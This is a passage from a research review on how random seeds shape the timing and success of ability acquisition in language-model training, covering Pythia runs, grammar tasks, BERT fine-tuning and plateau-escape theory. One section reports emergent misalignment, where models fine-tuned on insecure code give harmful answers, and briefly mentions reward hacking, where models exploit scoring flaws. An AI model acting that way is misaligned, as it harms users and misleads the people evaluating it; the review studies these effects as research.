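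The statistics in the table describe the models' weights rather than their abilities, so they don't directly show when the models learn things. All fifty runs also share a schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The rate rises during a short warm-up and then declines for the rest of training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the speed at which the models' internal representations changed roughly followed this schedule, peaking around step 2,000 and then falling. The weight statistics may follow it too, in which case the runs would change state at about the same time even if they acquired abilities at different times.

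A grammar test on the 410-million-weight models supports this caution. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject) in all ten seeds. Up to step 512, no seed reached 2% accuracy on a test that required both the singular and the plural verb to be right. By step 2,000, the median accuracy was 96.9% and the worst seed scored 88.5%. All ten seeds, including the two unstable ones, therefore learned agreement within the same 1,500 steps, although the first change of state came tens of thousands of steps later in some seeds than in others.

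Van der Wal and colleagues doubt that the early changes of state will reveal much about when circuits form, because these changes vary so little between seeds at most model sizes. Their benchmark results are more informative. On multiple-choice science questions, average accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 and stayed similar across most seeds at each model size. But the seeds often gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5.

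### Single abilities in the same runs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at single items directly. They used the same fifty Pythia runs but tested each ability with one prompt. There were four tasks:

- Copying: the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token.
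- In-context repetition: the model has to complete a word that it has already seen in the text, such as "tion" after "atten".
- Pattern completion: the model has to give the next number in a numbered list.
- Indirect object identification: in a sentence where John gives something to someone, the model has to name Mary, the other person mentioned.

Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present if the correct token was the model's top prediction at the end of training. They dated it to the midpoint between the first checkpoint where the model got the answer right and the checkpoint before. After step 1,000, the midpoint can be wrong by up to 500 steps. They found the first correct checkpoint by binary search, which works only if a model that has got the answer right does not later get it wrong, and they checked that this held.

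On the copying task, models of the same size trained from different seeds succeeded at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Indirect object identification was harder, and most models of around 124 million weights still couldn't do it when training ended. Across the tasks, larger models learned earlier on average. The true difference between sizes is probably larger than the difference in these averages, which exclude models that never succeeded.

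Baherwani and colleagues plot the step for each seed but give no standard deviations, so there is no CV to compare with the 10% for induction heads. The plots show that the timing varies across seeds by far more than the error from the checkpoints.

In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plot, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The scatter in timing is therefore not simply a result of using the top prediction as the threshold. If the probability had risen slowly, small differences between seeds could have moved the date of the transition a lot.

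### What changes when an ability appears

Baherwani and colleagues then examined what had changed inside the model during the jump. They compared the last checkpoint before the ability appeared with the first one after it. They recorded where each attention head in the later checkpoint attended in the prompt. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing only one head's attention pattern with its later one. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head's new pattern had contributed to the ability.

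When Baherwani and colleagues replaced the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together, the earlier model recovered most of the later model's performance. No single head accounted for the whole change. In the copying task, one of the 16 heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both.

This is good evidence that the earlier model already had most of what it needed and lacked only the right attention patterns. The effect is probably somewhat inflated, since Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by how much they helped on the same prompt. The experiment also does not explain why one seed learns the patterns tens of thousands of steps before another, because it compares two neighbouring checkpoints of the same run.

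### Why the results seem to conflict

From the same runs, Van der Wal and colleagues describe language-model training as largely stable across seeds, while Baherwani and colleagues describe abilities as appearing at random. The descriptions are compatible because they concern different measurements and mostly different abilities.

One difference is between an average over many prompts and a single prompt. Suppose that a model starts to answer each prompt correctly at its own time, made up of a shift common to the whole run and a shift specific to that prompt. The variance between seeds for a single prompt is then

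σ²(single prompt) = σ²(run) + σ²(prompt).

As a hypothetical example, suppose each run has a timing shift shared by all prompts, with a standard deviation of 100 steps, and a separate shift for each prompt, with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. The step at which the model learns a single prompt then has a standard deviation of about 1,005 steps. With 100 prompts, the step at which the model gets half of them right has a standard deviation of only about 160, because the prompt-specific shifts largely cancel out. Timing could therefore vary much more across the same ten seeds when measured on one prompt than on a benchmark.

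Baherwani and colleagues found that, within one model, different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, which is why they used single prompts. For seven of the 410-million-weight seeds, they compared the most influential heads for two copying prompts. On average, the two prompts shared 6 of the 26 heads involved, about five times the overlap expected by chance. The comparison included only models that solved every copying prompt in the sample. The other three seeds had solved the main prompt but failed at least one of the others, so success on a single prompt is an imperfect sign that a model has the general ability.

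Measurements of attention heads also differ from single prompts in how many heads they depend on. The prefix-matching score that Aoyama and colleagues use comes from the best head in the model, so it rises as soon as any head starts to work as an induction head. Copying a string correctly requires several heads to have learned their patterns. The time when the first of many heads forms is usually more predictable than the time when the last of several required heads forms.

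The kind of ability matters as well. In-context repetition is close to what an induction head does, and Baherwani and colleagues found that it appeared early even in the smaller models, although they dated it with a single prompt. Copying a longer string and identifying an indirect object came later and less reliably. In a separate experiment, they trained new models of 160 million weights and tested them every ten steps. In-context repetition appeared within the first 5,000 steps, but copying did not appear in any of the models by then. (They trained these models on different text from Pythia's, which may have delayed copying.)

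A likely reason is that almost any text gives a model practice at grammar and repeated phrases, so every seed gets this practice constantly from the start. Fewer passages reward a model for tracking who gave what to whom. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which compares four seeds of a small model, fits this explanation. It finds that the boundaries between stages of development differ only slightly across seeds, and that the largest differences come later, once the model has begun to treat different kinds of text pattern differently.

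The difference between early and late abilities may also explain why the studies disagree about model size. Aoyama and colleagues found that size had no effect on induction heads, while larger models had a clear advantage on the tasks Baherwani and colleagues used. Small models seem to form the simple, early circuits about as soon as large ones do, but they take longer to learn the more specific attention patterns.

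The same relative spread covers more steps late in training than early. A spread of 10% is 100 steps for a transition at step 1,000, which is too small to see between two Pythia checkpoints. For a transition at step 40,000 it is 4,000 steps, and the seeds would appear scattered over a dozen or more checkpoints. Counting in steps instead of percentages could therefore explain some, but not all, of the contrast between stable early circuits and random later abilities. With a spread of 10%, some seeds would succeed and others fail within Pythia's 143,000 steps only if the typical transition came close to the end of training, but the small models that learned to copy did so at points throughout the run.

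## Do seeds decide only when an ability arrives, or also whether it does?

Runs that ended before a transition, such as the small Pythia models that never learned to copy a string, may have stopped too soon. In that case, the seed affected only the timing. If more training would not have produced the transition, the seed also affected whether the network could gain the ability, and those runs have no transition time to forecast.

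### Two clusters of final scores

Zhao, Qin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on divided outcomes for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). They trained small transformers on two tasks, with 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. The counting task is to read two numbers and write out every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers and test sequences had 60. For addition, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. Runs lasted at most 10,000 steps for counting and 30,000 for addition, and all of them converged for the lengths used in training.

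On the longer test problems, runs of the same size often split into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. For addition, no run succeeded at the smallest sizes. The high-accuracy cluster appeared abruptly at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width, and at three layers when they varied depth. Larger models succeeded more often, but some addition runs failed even at the largest sizes.

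The accuracy score could have created the two clusters by itself, because it counts a 40-digit answer as wrong if a single digit is wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous error score:

error = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ Lᵢ(x),

where X is the set of test problems and Lᵢ(x) is the loss on the i-th token of problem x when all earlier tokens are correct. The score takes the worst token of each answer, since an average over tokens would hide a rare mistake, and it changes smoothly as the losses change. The addition runs still formed two clusters. The evidence from counting is weaker. Even in the most clearly divided setup, only about a quarter of runs failed, and their errors formed a wide bump instead of a tight cluster.

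For larger language models, Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, instead of repeating the pretraining. They randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, using 80 seeds per data mixture, then trained the whole model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

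Results for the half-billion-weight version depended on the share of MMLU questions. At 5%, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every model scored around 25% or better. The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss, however, had one smooth peak. Much of the split therefore reflects whether a model relearned the answer format, a narrower ability than answering exam questions well.

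### How gradual odds produce a sudden jump

Researchers usually train one model at each size and plot its score against size. On some tasks the curve stays flat and then jumps, which many people take as a sign that the ability needs a model of that size. Zhao and colleagues show that the jump can come from a success probability that rises gradually. If a run of size N succeeds with probability p(N), the average accuracy over many seeds is

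p(N) × (average of successful runs) + [1 − p(N)] × (average of failed runs).

In the following invented example, successful runs score 100% and failed runs score 0%.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average over many seeds | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| One possible single-seed curve | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

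The average rises by 20 points with each increase in size, but a single run can only score 0% or 100%, so a single seed's curve can change only by jumping. The same seed produces unrelated initialisations in networks of different shapes, so the five outcomes are effectively independent draws even if the seed is reused at every size. In this example, 57% of seeds would show a single jump from 0% to 100%, at a size that differs between seeds, and 41% would go up and down. The remaining 2% would succeed at every size or fail at every size.

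In the counting experiments, one seed's curve jumps abruptly as model size increases, while another's rises almost in a straight line. In the addition experiments, the most common accuracy also jumps at the size where successful runs begin to outnumber failed ones, although the average changes more smoothly. Someone who trained only one model per size would probably overestimate the threshold, because some smaller models had already succeeded. Similarly, Ootani's single-seed grokking runs suggested a hard limit on what the network could learn, but repeating them with more seeds refuted it.

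There can still be a minimum size below which no seed succeeds. Single-layer counting models never handled the longer sequences, however wide they were. Above the minimum, a larger model is not always more likely to succeed. As Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting models, average accuracy fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the average fell because runs became less likely to succeed.

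### Late arrival or permanent failure

These curves compare finished runs of different sizes and do not show what a failed run would have done with more training. There are two simple possibilities. Under late arrival, every run would eventually make the transition, and some stopped too early. The success rate at step T is then the share of transition times at or below T,

success rate = F(T) = 1 − S(T),

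where S is the survival curve introduced earlier. Under permanent failure, only a share π of runs can ever make the transition, because the others settle into a different solution. The success rate is then π × F(T), where F now describes only the runs that can succeed, and it never rises above π.

Suppose that 60% of runs have made the transition by step 10,000. This could be late arrival, where a run that has not yet made the transition always has the same chance of making it in the next step. It could also be permanent failure, where 60% of runs make the transition at times spread evenly between steps 2,000 and 8,000 and the rest never do.

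| Training step | Success rate under late arrival | Success rate under permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 37% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 60% |
| 40,000 | 97% | 60% |

Both explanations also produce two clusters of scores at step 10,000. If the transition takes 500 steps, only about 2% of the late-arrival runs are in the middle of it then, and nearly all the others score low or high. A bimodal distribution at the end of training is therefore no evidence that the failures are permanent.

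Continuing only the failed runs is a better test. With ten seeds, about four would have failed by step 10,000. In the late-arrival example, each of them has a 60% chance of making the transition by step 20,000, so all four would fail again only 2.6% of the time. If each had a 10% chance instead, all four would fail again 66% of the time. A finite extension can rule out transitions soon after the original cutoff, but not much later ones. Such delays do occur, since Manir and Rupa's late grokking run took about eight times as long as the average of the other three.

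The counting and addition results don't rule out either explanation. A run that has converged on the training lengths may still generalize later, as happens in grokking. The learning rate also declined during each run, so any run that had not yet generalized got ever smaller updates. If late arrival explains the failures, transition times must vary a lot between seeds. If they varied little, the success rate would rise from almost zero to almost 100% within a narrow range of model sizes, but the addition runs were split between success and failure across many sizes.

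The MMLU results fit late arrival slightly better. Doubling the share of MMLU questions in the mixture gives the model twice as much practice on them, and every seed succeeded once the share was high enough. The comparison between model sizes has the same ambiguity. At a share of 10%, all the models with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or better, but Zhao and colleagues trained them for five epochs and the smaller ones for only two. (The main text gives 80 seeds for each mixture, while an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.) Training the smaller models for longer on the 10% mixture would help separate the effects of size and practice.

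### When two grammar rules fit the same data

Experiments on English grammar provide clearer evidence, because the failed runs apply an identifiable wrong rule. The task is to turn a statement into a question. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The question examples in training fit both rules, and the final test contains only sentences on which they differ. A network that always follows the correct rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the simpler rule scores 0%.

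Earlier studies reported accuracies below 20% and concluded that transformers could not learn the correct rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, traced much of this failure to early stopping, which had ended training once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving. They trained ten seeds for 300,000 steps. At the best depth, average accuracy on the question task rose from under 40% at the usual stopping point to just under 90% at the end.

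This shows that most of those seeds learned late rather than never, but it doesn't settle what happens at other depths. The shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never reached 80% accuracy within the 300,000 steps. Those that fell short might have reached it with more training, or might never have.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) describes another kind of outcome, which fits neither explanation. Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures, also for 300,000 steps, and tested them every 2,000 steps. Runs with stable accuracy always ended at 0% or 100%. Other runs kept oscillating, even though their accuracy on familiar sentences was perfect and steady. They measured the oscillation by averaging the absolute change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next.

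An oscillating run can pass the test at one checkpoint and fail it at the next, so its final label depends partly on when training stops. It also has no single transition time, although a first-crossing rule would assign it one. The two clusters were clear only after Qin and colleagues set the unstable runs aside.

The strongest evidence for permanent failure on this task comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained 80 seeds per setup for 600,000 steps, twice as long as the other two groups. In one setup, 90% of the sentences that could support either rule supported the correct one. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Raising the share to 100% did not eliminate the failures. Three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, which suggests they were too small to apply either rule consistently.

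A network that scores 0% has learned the simpler rule thoroughly, and that rule already answers every question in the training set correctly, so the question examples do little to change it. The same was true of the late runs in the earlier experiments, but most of those did change. The extra 300,000 steps make it less plausible that the runs that still fail would change with more training, but they don't rule it out, particularly since the learning rate again declined during the run.

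### One hundred fine-tuned BERT models

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. All runs can start from the same pretrained weights, so the seed controls much less than it does in pretraining, but the final scores can still differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After a correction for the limited size of the test set, the estimates fell to 0.21 and 2.08, so the smaller model's runs hardly differed in real ability.

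Much larger differences can appear on examples unlike the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times for three epochs each, varying only the data order and the initialisation of the final classifier. The training set, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

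McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, which fails on a pair such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Guessing would score 50% on HANS. The table gives results for several kinds of pair where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

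| Pairs on which the shortcut fails | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Sentences with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| All five kinds together | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |

The models therefore learned MNLI equally well but differed greatly in how much they relied on the shortcut. But the overall scores do not look like two tight clusters, because an even split between 5% and 55% would have a standard deviation of about 25 points, twice the measured value. Many models must have fallen in between, so sorting all 100 into those that have the ability and those that lack it makes little sense.

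McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally good places to settle, called local minima, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. This is a form of the permanent-failure explanation. They measured each model only once, after three epochs, so their experiment cannot distinguish permanent failure from late arrival.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the same model for up to 20 epochs and found that three were too few. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A likely reason is that the shortcut clearly fails in only 727 of MNLI's 393,000 examples. The training loss on such examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

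Longer training raised the average but did not make the seeds agree. With longer training, Tu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 62.5% across five seeds on all of HANS, which also includes pairs where the shortcut works. The comparable average for the 100 models is about 57%. The standard deviation was 3.4 points after longer training, and the category results imply that it was at most about 4 points among the 100 models. Five seeds give only a rough estimate, but there is no sign that the differences between seeds were disappearing. Some of the failure therefore came from the ability arriving late, but some remained after longer training.

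Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested directly whether the 100 models had settled in different places. They took the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, and measured the loss of the blended networks

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

as α went from 0 to 1. Blending two models that did well on HANS caused no large rise in loss, and neither did blending two that did poorly. Blending one of each produced a clear barrier. The models thus formed two groups in separate low-loss regions, or basins. One group tended to use sentence structure, and the other treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

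Juneja and colleagues checked whether the weaker models only needed more time by tracking BERT models during fine-tuning on a different task, recognising duplicate questions. Models near the border between the two groups sometimes drifted towards the better one, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly fixed in it as training continued.

This is the best evidence in fine-tuning that runs settle into different solutions. It rules out the simplest version of late arrival, in which every weaker model steadily approaches the better solution. It cannot show that the central models would have stayed where they were indefinitely. Two networks with a barrier on the straight line between them may also be connected by a curved path around it. The drifting models suggest that, within the same set of runs, some weaker models are late and others have settled into a different solution,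 depending on the seed.

### Onset and failure in newer fine-tuned models

Preference training, a common way of adjusting a language model's behaviour, shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the one that people preferred. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) varied β, a setting that scales the preference term in the training formula, and trained three models with about seven billion weights for 200 steps at each value. The test compared the probability of correct and incorrect answers to a few short problems, and a positive score meant that the model favoured the correct answers.

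One of the models, Mistral-7B, had positive logic scores only in a narrow range of β around 0.01. Near the edges of that range, two seeds with the same β could end with scores of opposite sign. Across five seeds, the variance of the logic score peaked at β = 0.006, just below the range, where it was 27 times that of LLaMA-2-7B. A score near zero can change sign after a small shift, so opposite signs alone do not show that the seeds reached distinct solutions. Pollanen compares end points, not onset steps, so the peak in variance could reflect differences in timing or in outcome.

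A second experiment gives more direct evidence on whether extra training repairs a run. Five seeds trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 had an average logic score of +0.29. Another five runs, trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 steps at 0.01, averaged −0.12 (p = 0.032). The second group trained for twice as long but scored lower, so the last 200 steps did not undo the effect of the first 200. This is evidence against the idea that all runs approach the same end point at the same speed, although a longer second stage might still have eliminated the difference.

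Failed runs can also learn something useful. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) trained networks by trial and error to solve equations, and found that some seeds "escape" while others "stall". At least 85% of the equations that stalled seeds solved came from the class that was easiest in training, and on new equations these networks fell into short, repeated cycles of actions. With one modified training method, six of eight runs escaped. Like the successful networks, the stalled ones had essentially no inactive units, which is evidence against a simple loss of capacity. They seem instead to have settled on a partial solution, but their behaviour at the end of training does not show how long they would have stayed there.

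Knowing when onset occurs in each seed makes late arrival easier to assess. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report this for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models for 43 steps, with two seeds each, and saved a checkpoint about every five steps. They compared the model at each checkpoint with a version trained on secure code. The table shows the last step before a statistically significant decline on their own alignment test and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

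| Model | Alignment, seed 100 | Alignment, seed 200 | TruthfulQA, seed 100 | TruthfulQA, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 12 | No decline | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No decline | 36 | 20 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No decline | 28 | 12 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | No decline | 32 | No decline | No decline |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No decline | No decline | 31 | 20 |

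The alignment test results are what we would expect if the runs that showed no decline were only late. The two models that declined early did so with both seeds, while the three that declined with only one seed did so at step 28 or later, when little training remained. Qwen3-235B took twice as long to decline with one seed as with the other, and a similar ratio in any of those three models would put the slower seed's decline after the end of training.

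The significance test also affects which runs count as failures. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's alignment score fell by 1.34 points on a ten-point scale, more than Qwen3-235B's did with either seed (1.02 and 1.21). But only Qwen3-235B's declines were statistically significant, so the table lists DeepSeek's larger drop as no decline. *SimHack* (2026) avoids this problem by dating the onset of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring) to the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts do so.

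Neither seed was consistently faster. Llama-3.1-70B declined on the alignment test only with seed 200, but on TruthfulQA it declined 20 steps earlier with seed 100. Two seeds per model are too few to estimate the spread, and because checkpoints are five steps apart, a gap such as 8 versus 12 is uncertain.

The other seven models never declined significantly on the alignment test after training on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 declined significantly. A model that resists one dataset can therefore still decline after training on another, although the medical data overlapped much more closely with the test questions. Every run stopped after one epoch, so it is unknown whether the seven would have declined after more steps on insecure code.

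## Why would identical setups make the transition at different times?

Transition times differ even when every seed makes the transition, and measuring them does not explain why. Theorists have studied tasks simple enough to solve on paper, in which a network has to find a single hidden direction. Their formulas mostly give the average transition time, but the spread across seeds follows from the same equations.

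In the standard version, each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the label depends only on the sum w*·x, where w* is a fixed, hidden list of weights. The network has its own list, w. The overlap m between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so training starts from a tiny overlap,

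m₀ = |Z|/√d,

where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. With d = 10,000, a typical value is 0.01. The loss barely falls while m is small, which produces the plateau. The escape time T is the time at which m reaches some fixed value δ, such as 0.5.

### Exponential growth from a small random start

Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *Escaping mediocrity*, studied a task where the label is the square of w*·x. The average loss then depends on m², so it is flat at m = 0 and its slope near there is proportional to m. The overlap therefore grows in proportion to its current size:

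m(t) = m₀ exp(λt), which gives T = ln(δ/m₀)/λ.

Substituting the random start gives

T = [½ ln d + ln δ − ln|Z|]/λ.

Only the last term differs between seeds. The logarithm of |Z| has a mean of −0.635 and a standard deviation of π/√8, or about 1.11, so

mean of T = (½ ln d + ln δ + 0.635)/λ, and standard deviation of T = 1.11/λ.

The dimension d affects the mean but not the standard deviation. This is because halving the starting overlap always adds the same delay, (ln 2)/λ, however small the overlap already was. If λ is 0.001 per step and δ is 0.5, the mean is about 4,550 steps for d = 10,000 and 6,850 steps for d = 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of 1,110 steps in both cases. The CV falls from 0.24 to 0.16. (In Arnaboldi and colleagues' task, λ per step shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so the spread in steps does grow with d. The CV still falls.)

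The distribution has a longer tail on the late side. For d = 10,000, the fastest 5% of runs escape in at most 0.75 times the median time, and the slowest 5% take at least 1.55 times the median. Very early escapes are almost impossible because |Z| rarely exceeds 3. Late escapes require |Z| to be close to zero, and the chance of |Z| falling below a small value z is proportional to z. The share of runs still on the plateau therefore eventually shrinks by a factor of e with each additional 1/λ of time, which makes the late tail exponential.

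Random noise during training produces the same distribution. Mathematicians have studied how long small random shocks take to push a particle off an unstable point, such as the top of a hill. Bakhtin (2018), in *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium*, proved that as the shock strength ε shrinks, this exit time grows like ln(1/ε)/λ plus a random term whose distribution does not depend on ε. *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem* (2011) gives this term as ln(δ/|N|)/λ, where N is a normal random variable. This is the formula above with the noise in place of the random start. *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line* (2018) finds the same exponential tail for unusually late exits.

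A real run has both a random start and noisy updates. In this model their effects add up to another normal variable, so the standard deviation across seeds stays at 1.11/λ however much each contributes. When Arnaboldi and colleagues simulated several runs from one starting point with d = 3,000, noise made the individual runs differ but hardly changed the escape time. Their equations suggest that the effect of noise depends on the learning rate γ. If the labels contain no noise, the updates add 6γ/(1 − 6γ) times the variance of the random start. That is 6% at γ = 0.01, but 100% at γ = 1/12, the rate that escapes with the fewest examples. Even then, the average escape comes only 0.35/λ sooner, because the escape time depends on the logarithm of the total variance. Noise can therefore change which seeds are fast while having little effect on the average.

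### Annealed and quenched exit times

Arnaboldi and colleagues give two formulas for the average escape time, with names borrowed from statistical physics. Let θ be the fraction by which the loss must fall, not counting the part due to noisy labels. In this task that corresponds to δ = √θ. When θd is large, the formulas are very nearly

- annealed exit time = ln(θd)/(2λ)
- quenched exit time = average over Z of ln(θd/Z²)/(2λ)

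The annealed calculation averages the squared starting overlap over seeds and then finds one escape time. The quenched calculation finds the escape time for each seed and then averages those times. The quenched time is what someone would get by training many networks and averaging their transition times.

The quenched time is 0.635/λ later than the annealed time in any dimension. With d = 10,000 and θ = 0.25, the annealed time is 3.91/λ and the quenched time is 4.55/λ. Only the 32% of runs with |Z| above 1 have escaped by the annealed time. The average of Z² is 1, but a minority of large values pulls it up, so a typical run starts with less overlap than the value used in the annealed formula.

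Neither formula gives the spread in transition times, but the two differ only because starting points vary, so the gap between them is a rough sign of how much the spread matters.

### Why wider networks may be more regular

A network with many hidden units has many chances to start with a useful overlap. Suppose that growth starts from the combined size of k independent overlaps,

m₀ = √(Z₁² + … + Zₖ²)/√d.

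Eight overlaps are very unlikely to all be close to zero, though a single one easily can be. With k overlaps, the standard deviation of the escape time becomes ½√ψ′(k/2)/λ, where ψ′ is the trigamma function. For large k this is close to 1/(λ√(2k)).

| Number of overlaps k | Standard deviation of the escape time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11/λ |
| 2 | 0.64/λ |
| 4 | 0.40/λ |
| 8 | 0.27/λ |
| 32 | 0.13/λ |

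The result is similar if only the largest overlap counts. With k = 8, the standard deviation is then about 0.30/λ.

Arnaboldi and colleagues' simulations fit this pattern. Their annealed and quenched times differ by a constant in narrow networks and coincide in wide ones, as expected if the spread disappears with width. Width has much less effect on the average time. Without label noise, even an infinitely wide network needs only six times fewer examples than a single unit, and the number still grows as d ln d.

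Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, extended the analysis to labels that come from a second network, the teacher, with several hidden units. On the plateau, the overlaps between the trained network's units and the teacher's units all grow exponentially at the same rate, independently of one another. They point out that the unit with the best initial alignment determines when the network escapes the plateau. They also found numerically that the best learning rate is proportional to the width, and with that choice the growth rate λ does not depend on width.

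Bocchi and colleagues calculate the average fall in loss, but solving their equations separately for each random start also gives the spread in escape times. In one example, the teacher has three units, the starting overlaps are about 0.01, and the escape time is when the loss has fallen by 10%. Widening the network from three units to six doubles the number of overlaps from 9 to 18. This lowers the average escape time by only 4%, from about 2.85/λ to 2.75/λ, but lowers the standard deviation by 31%, from 0.25/λ to 0.17/λ.

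This benefit occurs only if any one of the overlaps can start the transition by itself, as when many attention heads could each learn the same pattern. For an ability that needs several different heads, such as copying a string, extra heads help only if they can replace the slowest one.

### A weaker initial signal

Some tasks give the network even less to work with at the start. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, classify tasks by their information exponent, here written q. If the average loss is expanded in powers of m around m = 0, q is the lowest power that appears. Near the start, the overlap then grows as

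dm/dt = c·m^(q−1),

where c is a constant. With q = 2 this is exponential growth. With q = 3 the growth rate is proportional to m², so an overlap ten times smaller grows a hundred times more slowly.

A small change to a task can change its exponent q. If the label is the cube of w*·x, q is 1 and the network needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Subtracting three times w*·x from the label removes the part that the network would have learned first. This raises q to 3, and the network then needs roughly d² examples, ignoring logarithms.

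For q = 3, solving the equation gives

T = (1/c)(√d/|Z| − 1/δ).

Halving |Z| now roughly doubles the escape time instead of adding a fixed delay. When d is large, the slowest 5% of runs take at least 11 times the median, and the slowest 1% take at least 54 times. The chance that a run lasts longer than t falls in proportion to 1/t, so the theoretical mean is infinite and a CV would be meaningless.

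Ben Arous and colleagues plot four runs each for q = 2 and q = 3, with d = 3,000. From random starts, the runs followed clearly different paths through the plateau. From a starting overlap of 0.5, they stayed close to each other and to the theoretical curve. Four runs are too few to show the shape of the distribution, but they show that the spread arises on the plateau and not in the descent that follows.

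Gradient noise should shorten the long tail. The runs that transition last start with an overlap almost exactly at zero, where the gradient is weakest, so even a little noise can move them away. If the accumulated noise is a tenth of the typical starting overlap, about 8% of runs start closer to zero than that, and for them noise matters more than the starting point. Once a run's starting point no longer matters, it has a roughly constant chance of escaping in each further period, so the power-law tail should become exponential, with a finite mean.

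The learning rate limits how much noise can help. Ben Arous and colleagues' proof that the network succeeds assumes a learning rate low enough that the accumulated noise is no larger than a typical starting overlap. With a much higher learning rate, noise could overwhelm the signal in every run, even those with a good start.

With an odd exponent such as 3, the sign of the starting overlap also matters. About half of all seeds start with a negative overlap, and the average gradient pushes that overlap towards zero, where the gradient vanishes. Without noise, these runs would never escape. Ben Arous and colleagues leave such starts out of their analysis, but in an experiment these runs would look like seeds that had failed permanently.

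The extreme tail also appears only when the whole run depends on one small number. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, analyse a network whose output is a product of several factors, each with one weight that matters. Each of these weights grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. In a network with three factors, a weight that starts at zero still grows if the other two are large enough, so an extreme delay occurs only if all three start near zero, which is far rarer than one weight starting there.

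### A chance event during training

Growth models assume that the network makes progress throughout the plateau, even if the loss does not show it. The alternative is that nothing useful happens until a lucky update. If every step has the same small probability p of triggering the transition, as in the earlier example of late arrival, then

P(T > t) = (1 − p)^t ≈ exp(−pt).

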